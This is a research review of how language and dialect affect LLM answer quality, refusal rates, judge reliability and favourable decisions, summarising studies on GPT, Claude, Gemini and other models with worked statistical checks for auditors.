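A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa between the two runs ranged from 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the language. It was 0.93 for Tsonga even though the model's ratings of Tsonga were poor, so a judge can repeat the same mistakes consistently. Giving the instructions in Indonesian instead of English made little difference (kappa 0.95), which suggests that an auditor can use one set of English instructions for every language.

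Longer texts are harder to rate. Hada and colleagues had GPT-4 rate texts from a GPT-4 application for fluency, content, instruction-following, offensive material and invented facts. It agreed with the majority of the native speakers 97% of the time in English but only 78% of the time in Japanese, though the Japanese raters agreed with one another in 91% of cases. It also tended to give higher scores than people did, so it would probably have missed faults in the Japanese texts.

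### GPT-4o and native speakers on misgendering

In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarise 20 meeting transcripts in each language studied, with and without instructions for avoiding misgendering. Three native speakers per language scored the summaries, and so did GPT-4o.

GPT-4o agreed moderately with the majority of the speakers on whether a summary assumed a gender that the transcript did not state (kappa of 0.42). Its agreement was lower on whether the summary got a stated gender wrong (0.14) and on overall quality (0.03). Nearly all the summaries received high quality scores, which makes a high kappa difficult to reach, but the speakers still reached 0.63 among themselves.

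The researchers also grouped the languages into classes by how much text and labelled data exists for each. GPT-4o's disagreement with people about gender mistakes was largest in two middle classes, which include Ukrainian, Polish and Italian. For quality, only the class containing Welsh and Norwegian stood out. GPT-4o also reported far more misgendering in Welsh than the native speakers did. Its disagreement with people therefore did not simply grow as the data became scarcer, and an auditor who checks the judge only in the language with the least data could miss its worst errors.

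After the researchers added the instructions, native speakers found slightly more gender mistakes in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, while GPT-4o wrongly reported fewer. With only 20 transcripts per language, each of these differences could come from one or two summaries.

### Verdicts on the same answer in many languages

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, judge parallel versions of correct answers, across 25 languages in all. They report an average kappa of about 0.3 and conclude that such judges are not yet reliable.

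That average combines very different results. In a reading test, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 97.7% of the answers but had a kappa of only 0.14. At that acceptance rate, verdicts in any two languages would match about 95% of the time by chance alone, and the kappa implies that they actually matched 96% of the time. The low kappa is not alarming here because the verdicts rarely differed. With summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 56%, and its kappa of 0.17 implies that verdicts in two languages matched only 59% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-4o.

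Newer models score answers much more consistently across languages when the question has a definite answer. Liu and colleagues had GPT-6.1 judge whether answers to exam questions in 23 languages were correct, and its verdict matched the one it gave in English 97.8% of the time. But its ratings of the quality of longer responses in 47 language varieties had a correlation of only 0.30 with human ratings.

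Two cheaper judges in the study made opposite mistakes. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, accepted more wrong answers in languages with little training data. Its verdicts in Yoruba matched its English verdicts only 77.5% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B more often rejected right answers in languages other than English. An auditor would therefore tend to overrate Yoruba answers with Jev and underrate them with Qwen.

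### Refusals and unreadable answers

The averages also depend on how the auditor handles replies that contain no answer. Suppose she sends 100 questions in each language, and every real answer scores 4. The model refuses 2 questions in English and 15 in Turkish. If she gives refusals a score of 1, the averages are 3.94 and 3.55, a gap of 0.39. If she leaves them out, both averages are 4. The first method counts a difference in refusal rates as a difference in quality, and the second leaves that difference out of the comparison.

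Leaving refusals out of the average can also make the language with more refusals look better. Suppose 20 of the questions are hard and their answers score 3, while answers to the other 80 score 4.25. The model answers all 100 in English, for an average of 4.0, but refuses 15 of the hard ones in Turkish, where the remaining 85 answers average 4.18. The Turkish average is higher even though Turkish speakers get less help. The auditor should report the refusal rates and then compare scores only for questions that the model answered in both languages.

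Unreadable replies need the same treatment, but the fault may lie in the auditor's own software. For example, a script may fail to read a number with a Turkish decimal comma. Saving the raw replies lets the auditor tell a failed script from a bad answer. A tight length limit can also cut off the judge's reply before the verdict. Yin raised the limit because DeepSeek, the judge in that study, often wrote long reasoning first.

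### Testing the scorer

Suppose the auditor has 500 English and 500 Turkish answers to the same questions. She shuffles them and removes anything that identifies the model or the purpose of the audit. She can't hide the language of an answer from its reader, so she also takes a sample from each set, translates it into the other language and has the judge score both versions:

| Original language | Score in English | Score in Turkish |
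|---|---|---|
| English | 4.1 | 3.7 (translated) |
| Turkish | 4.0 (translated) | 3.8 |

Translating in only one direction would mislead her, because a translation may be worse than the original. The English answers lose 0.4 points in Turkish, which is the judge's bias plus the damage from translation. The Turkish answers gain 0.2 points in English, which is the bias minus the damage. If the damage is the same in both directions, the bias is the average of the two:

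bias = (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3

The damage is then 0.1. The original answers differed by 0.3 points (4.1 − 3.8), so the judge's bias accounts for the whole gap.

Translation into Turkish may damage answers more than translation into English, so she also needs people who read both languages well to score a sample of the original answers in each, without seeing the judge's scores. The same raters then apply the same scale to both languages, although they may have a language bias of their own. At least two of them should score each sampled answer so that she can measure how much they agree.

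For each language, she reports how often the judge agrees with the raters and the average of the judge's score minus theirs. She includes the average difference because a judge that scored every English answer exactly 0.3 points too high would still correlate perfectly with the raters. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, she needs about 110 answers per language for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.3 points.

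Researchers often fail to check model judges against people or known answers where this matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work or in languages with little data. Eight did no such check, and others checked the judge only in English, including one that used it in five languages.

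## Whether English prompts get better answers

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually gave more accurate, complete or useful answers in English than in other languages. The advantage ranged from about one percentage point to 35, depending on the language and task.

### Health questions in four languages

In *Better to Ask in English*, Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023) put 2,070 health questions to GPT-3.5 in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. The questions came from three English collections that give each question a reference answer from a medical source. The researchers machine-translated the questions and had people check the translations. They tested whether the model's answers were correct, whether it gave similar answers when asked again, and whether it could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

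GPT-3.5 graded the correctness of its own answers by comparing each one with the reference answer and assigning one of four labels. The table combines results from the three collections.

| GPT-3.5's answer, compared with the reference | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More complete and appropriate | 89.7% | 79.8% | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| Less complete and appropriate | 5.7% | 11.4% | 11.7% | 28.3% |
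| Neither similar nor contradictory | 4.0% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| Contradictory | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

In the paper's summary, Jin and colleagues report that the share of answers given the best label was on average 18.12% lower outside English. The decrease is in percentage points, and it averages a large gap for Hindi with much smaller ones for Spanish and Chinese. They also report that GPT-3.5 was 5.82 times more likely to give incorrect answers in the other languages. This ratio is based on just 11 contradictory answers in English, with three in each of two collections and five in the third. With two more contradictory English answers in each collection, the ratio would have been 3.8.

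GPT-3.5 may also be worse at judging Hindi answers than English ones, so the researchers asked medical experts to check 103 labels per language. The experts agreed with about 94% of the labels in English, 95% in Spanish, 78% in Chinese and 84% in Hindi. They saw GPT-3.5's reasoning before they decided, which probably raised the agreement rates. The team also found only two experts for Chinese and one for Hindi. Even if every disputed Hindi label was too harsh, that would explain less than half of the 35-point gap. The Chinese gap is only 12.5 points, so wrong labels could account for all of it.

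To test consistency, which does not guarantee correctness, the researchers asked each question ten times and measured how similar the replies were. At temperature 0, English and Spanish did not differ significantly on any measure, while Chinese and Hindi replies varied more. At temperature 1, Spanish replies also varied more than English ones in wording, though not in topic. Hindi replies varied a great deal in wording, but their score for overall meaning was 0.94, only slightly below the 0.97 for English.

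In the last test, GPT-3.5 classified possible answers to questions as right or wrong. On the largest collection, its F1 score at temperature 1 was 0.85 in both English and Spanish, 0.73 in Chinese and 0.65 in Hindi. On a smaller collection, it scored 0.73 in English and between 0.62 and 0.67 in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi.

English and Spanish were close on consistency and on one test of recognising right answers, but Spanish was ten points behind on completeness. A Spanish speaker who asked the same question twice would have received much the same answer both times, but the answer would have left something out more often than an English one.

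### An exam with almost no gap

*From algorithms to operating room* (He, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found almost no English advantage when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered a much larger set of medical questions. The set contained 5,647 multiple-choice questions from the official practice bank for a Chinese anaesthesiology exam.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 54.5% | 69.5% |
| Right in Chinese | 53.2% | 68.4% |
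| Right only in English | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Right only in Chinese | 10.7% | 10.9% |

He et al. conclude that both models did better in English, but the evidence is weak. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for GPT-3.5 and 0.10 for GPT-4. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 improved the score by 15 points in either language, more than ten times as much as switching to English.

Although the totals differed little, each model was right in only one of the two languages for almost 23% of the questions. Some of this disagreement would appear even if the language stayed the same, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.7. They did not report how often a model went from right to wrong when they repeated a question in the same language, so the share due to language is unknown.

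GPT-3.5 scored 12.5 points lower in Chinese than in English on the health questions, but only 1.3 points lower on the exam. Since the model and the language are the same, the difference must come from the tests. The model only had to pick an option on the exam, but it had to write its own answers to the health questions. The scoring of those answers rewarded completeness, so a short answer in Chinese could score lower even if everything in it was true.

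The direction of translation matters too. Jin and colleagues machine-translated English questions into Chinese, so any translation errors affected the Chinese version. For the exam questions, which were originally in Chinese, two anaesthesiologists used ChatGPT to translate them into English and corrected the result until it matched the original when translated back. Any remaining errors would have lowered the English score.

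Results also differ between languages on the same test. In the health study, the gap in completeness was 10 points for Spanish and 35 for Hindi. An auditor can't apply a figure for one language or one kind of question to another.

### Answers and refusals in 74 languages

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models*, covered far more languages with far fewer questions. They took 30 ordinary questions people typed into Google and 30 harmful requests, machine-translated both sets into 74 languages, and sent them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B.

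For the ordinary questions, the researchers translated the replies into English and gave each an F1 score based on the words it shared with a reference answer. GPT-3.5 scored 0.17 in English, its best language, and 0.07 on average. These scores measure word overlap rather than the share of answers that were correct, so a long, correct answer scores poorly because it contains many words that the reference lacks. When the researchers asked for the names of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, the English answer they quote also gave the dates, while the Russian one gave only the names and so matched the reference more closely. This effect of length may be why Gemma scored highest in Greek and Llama 2 in Danish.

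The pattern was clearer for harmful requests. Across the four models, 1.0% of replies in English, French, Russian and Spanish gave harmful help, compared with 27.7% in Bengali, Georgian, Nepali and Maithili. GPT-3.5 averaged 12.3% over all 74 languages. With only 30 requests per language, the ranking of individual languages is uncertain, but the difference between the two groups is too large to be due to chance. The researchers counted irrelevant and confused replies separately, so the harmful replies addressed the request well enough to help.

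Fewer refusals in Bengali mean that a person who wants harmful instructions gets a more useful reply, but other people are less safe. The lower refusal rate therefore does not make Bengali a better language to ask in.

Dong and colleagues also tested a remedy that translates the question into one or more other languages, asks the model in each, and chooses the reply most similar to the rest. For GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, average quality was highest when they translated the question into English alone. This suggests that the models could often produce a good answer in English when they failed to in the user's language. The comparison slightly favors English, because English replies did not have to be translated before scoring. Each question took about ten seconds with GPT-3.5. Translation can also remove information the model needs, such as the user's country, so the method is riskier for questions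 about local law than for general knowledge.

### Advice with a different cultural background

Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, tested five openly available models, none of them from OpenAI, on 20 requests for advice about subjects such as health, business and education. They asked in English, Chinese, Hindi, Hebrew, Swahili and Brazilian Portuguese, generated ten answers to each question, and had a model score the answers out of five. English answers scored best overall, and answers in Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili scored consistently lower than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese.

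A judge may favour English text, so Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English, and had the judge score them again. The answers first written in English still scored higher, even when the judge read them in Hindi. This is good evidence that the original Hindi answers really were worse.

Jain and Chopra go further and conclude that the language of an answer does not affect the judge's score. Their comparison can't establish that, because a judge with a modest bias towards English could still rank the answers in this order. They ran the check only for Hindi, so the lower scores in Swahili and Hebrew are less certain.

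The answers differed in content as well as quality. The researchers translated them into English and used the judge to identify which culture's context each one reflected. For most answers, the judge chose a culture associated with the language of the original question, although the questions mentioned no country or culture. An answer that assumes an Indian setting may suit someone in Delhi better than the English answer would, but it may mislead a Hindi speaker in London. A single quality score does not show whether the assumed setting fits the user.

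The language of a question also affected factual accuracy. One of the models, Qwen3-14B, answered more than 750 questions about the cultures of 29 regions, and its accuracy for each country changed with the language. As a control, the researchers added random characters to the questions. This lowered accuracy, but different strings of characters did not produce differences like those between languages.

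### English and Turkish advice about braces

The orthodontists Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, compared English and Turkish answers from GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wrote 60 messages from imaginary patients worried about pain, cost or how braces would look in a school photo. In May 2026, they sent each model every message once in each language. Three Turkish orthodontists then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing which model had written them.

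In the study's main comparison, answers averaged 3.92 in English and 3.51 in Turkish on a five-point scale. This 0.41-point gap gives a large standardised difference, 2.71, because each answer's score is averaged over six qualities and three raters, which leaves little variation between answers. The comparison also includes Gemini's English answers but not its Turkish ones, because 48 of the 60 Turkish answers broke off before the end. Gemini's English answers averaged 547 words, about twice as long as the other models', and longer answers tended to score higher.

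A fairer estimate uses only GPT-4o and Claude and compares answers to the same patient. On that basis, Turkish answers scored 0.34 points lower. GPT-4o lost 0.40 points and Claude 0.29. The gap differed a lot between qualities:

| Quality | Points lower in Turkish |
|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.69 |
| Accuracy | 0.44 |
| Respect for the patient's own decisions | 0.38 |
| Completeness | 0.32 |
| Safety | 0.12 |
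| Fit to the individual patient | 0.10 |

The largest gap therefore concerns warmth rather than accuracy or completeness.

The accuracy gap is less certain than it looks because the reliability of the accuracy scores was only 0.03, where 0 means that the raters did not agree at all on which answers were better. Ozcan and Allaf attribute this to nearly all the scores being 4 or 5. However, if all three raters had marked the Turkish answers down by 0.44 points, that alone would have produced much more agreement, so the gap probably comes mostly from one rater. For empathy, the reliability was 0.56, so the raters at least partly agreed.

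The same orthodontists scored both languages, but native Turkish speakers may notice an awkward or cold phrase more easily in Turkish than in English. Scoring translated answers, as Jain and Chopra did, would have tested for this. Length may explain part of GPT-4o's gap, because its answers averaged 288 words in English and 190 in Turkish. However, one Turkish word often expresses what takes several in English. Claude's answers were almost equally long in both languages but still scored lower in Turkish.

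These models are newer than GPT-4 but no longer the newest. GPT-6.1's judgments of exam answers hardly depended on the language, which suggests that it understands such questions about equally well in many languages. But a model that can recognise a good answer in Turkish may still write worse answers in Turkish than in English.

### Ten varieties of English

Answer quality also varies among people who write to a model in English. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on ten varieties of English, using real letters, text messages and social media posts about everyday life. Two were Standard American and Standard British English, and the other eight were African-American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English.

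The researchers first checked whether GPT-3.5 replied in the writer's variety of English. For each variety, they chose ten typical features, such as the British word "flat" for an apartment, and counted how many features from about 50 messages also appeared in the replies. The replies kept 78% of the features of Standard American English and 72% of those of Standard British English, but only 16% for Indian, 13% for Nigerian and 10% for Kenyan English, and 2 to 4% for the rest. British spelling appeared in 45% of the messages in Standard British English but in only about 5% of the replies.

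Most readers would not call an answer worse just because it is in standard English, so in the second study at least 11 native speakers of each variety rated replies for nine qualities on five-point scales. Half were ordinary GPT-3.5 replies. For the other half, the researchers told GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to match the style and tone of the message.

| Quality | GPT-3.5's ordinary replies: eight varieties compared with the two standard ones | GPT-3.5: imitating compared with ordinary | Imitating: GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5 |
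|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 19% higher | 9% higher | 18% higher |
| Demeaning content | 25% higher | No significant change | No significant change overall |
| Condescension | 15% higher | No significant change | No significant change |
| Understanding of the message | 9% lower | 6% lower | 10% higher |
| Naturalness | 8% lower | No significant change | No significant change |
| Warmth | Similar for most varieties | No significant change | 6% higher |
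| Respect | 10% higher | No significant change | No significant change |

The percentages are changes in average ratings, not in the number of replies that contained a stereotype. A 19% increase could mean that the average rose from 2.0 to about 2.4.

Speakers of all eight varieties rated the ordinary replies as more condescending than speakers of the standard varieties did. Replies to Indian and Jamaican English got the highest ratings for demeaning content. Stereotyping increased for all eight varieties except African-American English, which surprised the researchers because many other studies had found bias against that variety.

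GPT-4 understood the messages better than GPT-3.5 and replied more warmly, but the raters found more stereotypes in its replies. One Singaporean called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply "slightly cringeworthy". Stereotyping increased more for the two standard varieties (39%) than for the other eight (14%), so GPT-4 narrowed the gap mainly by doing worse for speakers of standard English. The researchers tested GPT-4 only with the instruction to imitate, so their results don't show whether its ordinary replies contained more stereotypes than GPT-3.5's.

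Fleisig and colleagues used different messages for each of the ten varieties, whereas a disparity audit would send the same message in all ten. The American and British texts were Reddit posts, the Singaporean ones were text messages, and several others were personal letters. A different group of people also rated each variety, so some of the gap may come from the kind of text or from how each group used the scale. Most of the raters lived in Europe or North America, and speakers in Nigeria or Singapore might have reacted differently. The study does measure well how replies come across to the people who speak each variety, which a model judge could easily miss.

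### Dialect in later models

Later studies used matched texts. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.5, on about 300 problems in maths, algorithms, logic and planning, each written in both Standard American and African-American English. All the model families were less accurate on the African-American English versions.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, studied judgements about the writer rather than the quality of answers. They gave ten openly available models 260 sentences in four varieties and measured how likely each model was to describe the writer as "reliable", "shady" and so on when choosing a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with Standard American English, the models linked African-American English and Nigerian Pidgin more strongly with negative words, and Nigerian Standard English less strongly.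 The effects were small, with standardised differences of 0.18 for African-American English and 0.12 for Pidgin, and only modestly larger than the differences between trivial descriptions, such as a person who likes red and one who likes blue.

In Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), Orji overstates the case by saying that any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else" because the sentences mean the same thing. The American sentences were based on tweets, while a language model wrote the Nigerian ones. The Nigerian Standard English sentences were more predictable to the models than the American ones, probably because they were more formal, and a formal style could itself make a tenant seem more reliable.

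### Why English has an advantage

Most researchers first explain the differences between languages by the training text, much of which is in English. Jin and colleagues put the English share at nearly 90% for Llama 2. Dong and colleagues arranged 74 languages by their share of Llama 2's training text and found that the four models generally refused harmful requests more reliably in languages with a larger share. Fleisig and colleagues found a similar pattern within English. In its replies, GPT-3.5 kept more features of varieties from countries with larger populations, which probably produce more text.

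These are only correlations. Languages with little training text also tend to have worse machine translation, so the models may have received worse questions. DeepSeek's models probably learned from more Chinese text than OpenAI's did, but He and colleagues did not give DeepSeek the exam questions in English, so the exam results do not offer a better test. Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of 0.92 between how unpredictable a variety was to the models and how negatively they judged its speakers, but with only four data points, one average for each variety, the p-value is about 0.08.

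Yang looked more directly at what models learn from a text by measuring the direction in which it pushes their weights. The same problem written in two dialects pushed the weights in more different directions than two unrelated texts in standard English did. This suggests that the models did not treat the dialects as different ways of saying the same thing, since the two versions should then have pushed the weights in similar directions. Training on plenty of standard English may therefore help a model with other varieties less than one would expect. Yang measured this on models that had already finished this stage of training, so the result does not show how the difference developed.

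The second proposed cause is the way software splits words into tokens. The software builds its list of tokens from a sample of text, so a common English word is often a single token, while a rarer word or spelling needs several. In Yang's example, "building" can be one token, while "buildin'" may take three. A request with more tokens costs more, and fragments of words may be harder for a model to interpret.

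Yang found that African-American English needed only 0.07 more tokens per word than the standard version. Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than standard American English, so extra tokens are unlikely to explain why Fleisig's raters found the replies to those varieties condescending. In a more direct test, Yang made nine models read every text one character at a time, which removes the difference in how words are split. The accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four. The way words are split when a model reads a prompt therefore does not seem to cause the gap, though it may have affected what the models learned during training.

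This test compared only dialects of English, and the difference in token counts between English and Turkish is larger. Ozcan and Allaf suggest that Gemini's Turkish answers may have broken off because Turkish words used up the 2,000-token limit. The words alone are unlikely to have done so, because the unfinished answers averaged only about 115 words. Each word would have needed about 17 tokens to reach the limit, unless hidden reasoning had used up much of it. The researchers did not record why each answer stopped.

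The third explanation is that developers do most of their post-training in English. The best evidence that post-training matters comes from two of the models that Jain and Chopra tested. Magistral and Sarvam-M started from the same version of Mistral Small, and Sarvam-M received further training for use in India. Sarvam-M did better in English and Hindi, while Magistral did better in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Since the two models share their early training, the difference must come from later training. Jain and Chopra did not test the original Mistral model, so it is unclear whether the later training improved performance in some languages or worsened it in others.

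Refusals also depend on what developers add after a model's initial training. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro come from the same research at Google, but Gemma gave harmful help in 27.4% of replies and Gemini in 0.6%. Gemini gave none in 63 of the 74 languages. Separate filters blocked about 31% of the requests that Gemma answered and Gemini did not. The two models also differ in size, so post-training may not explain the rest.

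Yang tested how reward models score dialects. These models score replies during post-training, and the main model learns to produce replies that score higher. The reward models gave words found only in African-American English higher scores than words found only in standard English, but they sometimes penalised the dialect when scoring complete pieces of reasoning, depending on the task and the reward model. Post-training could therefore add to the gap, but the penalty was inconsistent, and none of the studies tested the post-training of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

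## Whether English prompts get more favourable decisions

Studies of how prompt language affects verdicts, scores and sums of money have conflicting results, and in several of them English prompts led to the less favourable outcome.

No published audit appears to have varied gender, race and prompt language together on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and found better outcomes in English. Anyone claiming that English gets better outcomes has to combine separate studies, many of which tested other models.

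*Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) came closest to auditing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for disparities by gender, race and language together. It varied gender, cultural background, age and language, but only in English and Dutch, and it tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, not GPT-4. Other audits left out race or language. *How Prevalent is Gender Bias in ChatGPT?* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2023) compared German and English responses but did not vary race. *Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2023) varied the gender and ethnicity of job applicants but used only Dutch prompts. Fleisig and colleagues compared varieties of English, not different languages. Young and Matthews plan to repeat their pain audit in four languages and have published draft translations.

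### Yes or no in English and Dutch

Huijzer and Chen used 70 requests of about 120 words each, covering matters such as loans, visas, job offers and organ transplants. Each request included arguments for and against. The researchers replaced American references with neutral ones, had Claude 3 translate the texts into Dutch, and had a person check the translations. The models could answer only "Yes" or "No" ("Ja" or "Nee" in Dutch), and the researchers recorded the probability of a yes. The table gives the averages over all the people described in the requests.

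| Model | Signal of gender and background | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Explicit label | 52.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Name | 50.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | Explicit label | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o | Name | 83.3% | 81.0% |

GPT-3.5 was far more likely to approve a request in Dutch. The noise floor can't explain this, because in a trial with 200 prompts the probability of a yes varied by only a few millionths. The small number of requests is a bigger concern. If the language changes the answer to one request in five, the smallest difference that 70 requests can reliably detect is:

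2.8 × √(0.2 / 70) ≈ 0.15

The differences of 26 and 29 percentage points for GPT-3.5 are well above that. GPT-4o's difference in favour of English is only about two points, which one or two changed answers out of 70 would produce.

Huijzer and Chen also give separate averages for requests with a 5 to 95% probability of a yes. With explicit labels, their figures imply that GPT-3.5 was almost certain to refuse about 21 requests in English and five in Dutch, and almost certain to approve about 20 in English and 46 in Dutch. The difference between the languages therefore comes largely from requests where the answer was almost certain.

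The cause is unclear. GPT-3.5 might approve more requests in Dutch because it misses the arguments against them, but Lippens cites research in which ChatGPT did about as well in Dutch as in English on certain language tasks. GPT-3.5 may instead have a stronger tendency to answer "Ja" than "Yes". An auditor could test this by asking half the questions in reverse ("Should the bank reject this loan?"), so that a yes is sometimes the unfavourable answer.

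### Universities score higher in their own language

In *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for advice in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and German. Each prompt named three universities, three cities to move to or three travel destinations, and the model had to discuss the advantages and disadvantages of each and score it out of ten. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 points in English and 10 in Chinese.

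The researchers compared each place with the same rivals in every language, so a stronger set of rivals can't explain a lower score. They also adjusted for the fact that a model may give higher scores to everything in one language. They then calculated:

home advantage = average score in the country's own language − average score in all six languages

The next table shows their average results for universities in four English-speaking countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia) and five others (China, Japan, France, Germany and South Korea). The figures are adjusted scores, so they are not exact points out of ten.

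| Model | Reasoned step by step? | English-speaking countries, in English | Other countries, in their own languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 0.01 | 0.29 |

All three models tended to favour places where people speak the language of the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this in English too, favouring places in English-speaking countries. With the other two models, English prompts gave these places almost no advantage on average, though results varied by country. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo scored American and British universities lower in English than across the six languages overall, and Canadian and Australian universities higher.

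These figures can't show whether English prompts bring higher scores in general, because the adjustment removes any such difference. They also measure what is favourable to a university, not to the student who asks. A Korean university may be a better choice for someone who writes in Korean, since they can probably follow lectures there. But a student who wants to study abroad and asks in Korean would get advice biased towards staying at home. An auditor could separate these cases by stating the student's nationality and languages in every version of the prompt.

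### The price of an hour's wait

In *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025), a model acts as the assistant of someone who has just arrived for an appointment. The person is offered a partial refund for waiting, and the assistant must accept or decline. The researchers tried 100 amounts between €0.10 and €1,000 and repeated each offer five times. They used the answers to estimate the refund at which a model would accept half the time. The table shows this refund for an hour's wait.

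| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | Over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | Over €1,000 | Over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

The payment was higher than in English in 16 of the 18 comparisons, all except GPT-4o and Claude in Chinese. Cedro and colleagues describe the increases as up to two orders of magnitude, but Llama's increase in Chinese is at least three, from less than €1 in English to more than €1,000.

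Differences in the cost of living don't explain the pattern well, because all the offers were in euros and an hour in China is not worth a thousand times as much as an hour in an English-speaking country. Wording may explain some of the smaller differences. When the researchers reworded the English prompt, for example by using the first person or making the appointment one with a lawyer, GPT-4o's price ranged from €2.49 to €8.90. Its French and Chinese prices fall within that range, and only its Dutch price falls outside it. The study used only one translation per language, so the translator's word choices may account for some of the remaining differences.

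If a higher payment counts as more favourable, English speakers usually got less favourable decisions. But a higher price isn't always better for the user. Gemini accepted 20 cents for an hour of the user's time in English, and Mixtral turned down €1,000 for the same hour in Dutch. Both decisions serve the user badly. Between those extremes, the right price depends on the user, and the study did not ask any users what they would accept.

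### The same advertisements in three languages

Wang, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, measured how much GPT-4o's answers varied on identical prompts before comparing languages. The model judged whether an advertisement was a good, fair or bad match for a search query. The researchers took 2,000 pairs of queries and advertisements from real records, translated them into Chinese and Finnish, and sent the English version twice. They repeated the procedure ten times.

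| | English | Chinese | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label as the first English version | 94.6% | 83.7% | 81.8% |
| Labelled "good" | 55.8% | 59.5% | 54.4% |
| Labelled "bad" | 8.0% | 7.1% | 11.2% |

(To protect business information, Microsoft shifted the percentages by undisclosed amounts. The differences within each row are still correct.)

The disagreement beyond the noise floor is about 11 percentage points for Chinese and 13 for Finnish.

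Most of those changes cancelled out. Chinese prompts produced 3.7 points more "good" labels than English prompts, and Finnish prompts produced 3.2 points more "bad" labels. The researchers tested the difference between Chinese and Finnish for significance, but did not test either language against English. If about one label in six changed, as the table suggests, differences of less than about 1.8 points could come from the choice of advertisements. The differences from English in "bad" labels for Chinese and "good" labels for Finnish are both smaller than that.

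The researchers also tested a smaller model, Qwen-7B, that they had trained for this task. On average, it rated the Finnish versions most relevant, then the English, then the Chinese, the reverse of GPT-4o's order. A property of the languages or the translations alone would probably have affected both models in the same direction.

A favourable label here benefits the advertiser, but it benefits the user only if it is right, since an irrelevant advertisement labelled "good" wastes her time. The researchers also tested demographic wording, but not in combination with language.

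### Answers about governments

The strongest evidence of a language effect in GPT-3.5 comes from questions about politics. For *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked the model about China's leaders, institutions and political system in Chinese and in English. They translated each pair of answers into the same language and removed the labels. Nine research assistants then chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government, and 75.3% of the time they picked the one from the Chinese prompt.

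For questions that weren't about China, the raters picked the answer from the Chinese prompt about half the time. This is a useful control, because if translated Chinese text simply sounded more positive, the raters should have preferred it on other subjects too. The 75.3% is a share of comparisons, though, and doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were.

The researchers then used model judges to test more models. For questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 72.6% of pairs with GPT-3.5, 84.0% with GPT-4o, 68.8% with Claude Sonnet and 88.2% with Claude Opus. The result also held for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. For questions about the British and American governments, neither language produced clearly more favourable answers.

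To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. For countries with little press freedom, prompts in the local language generally produced answers more favourable to the government than English prompts did. For countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed almost no difference, while the OpenAI models' answers tended to be slightly more favourable in English.

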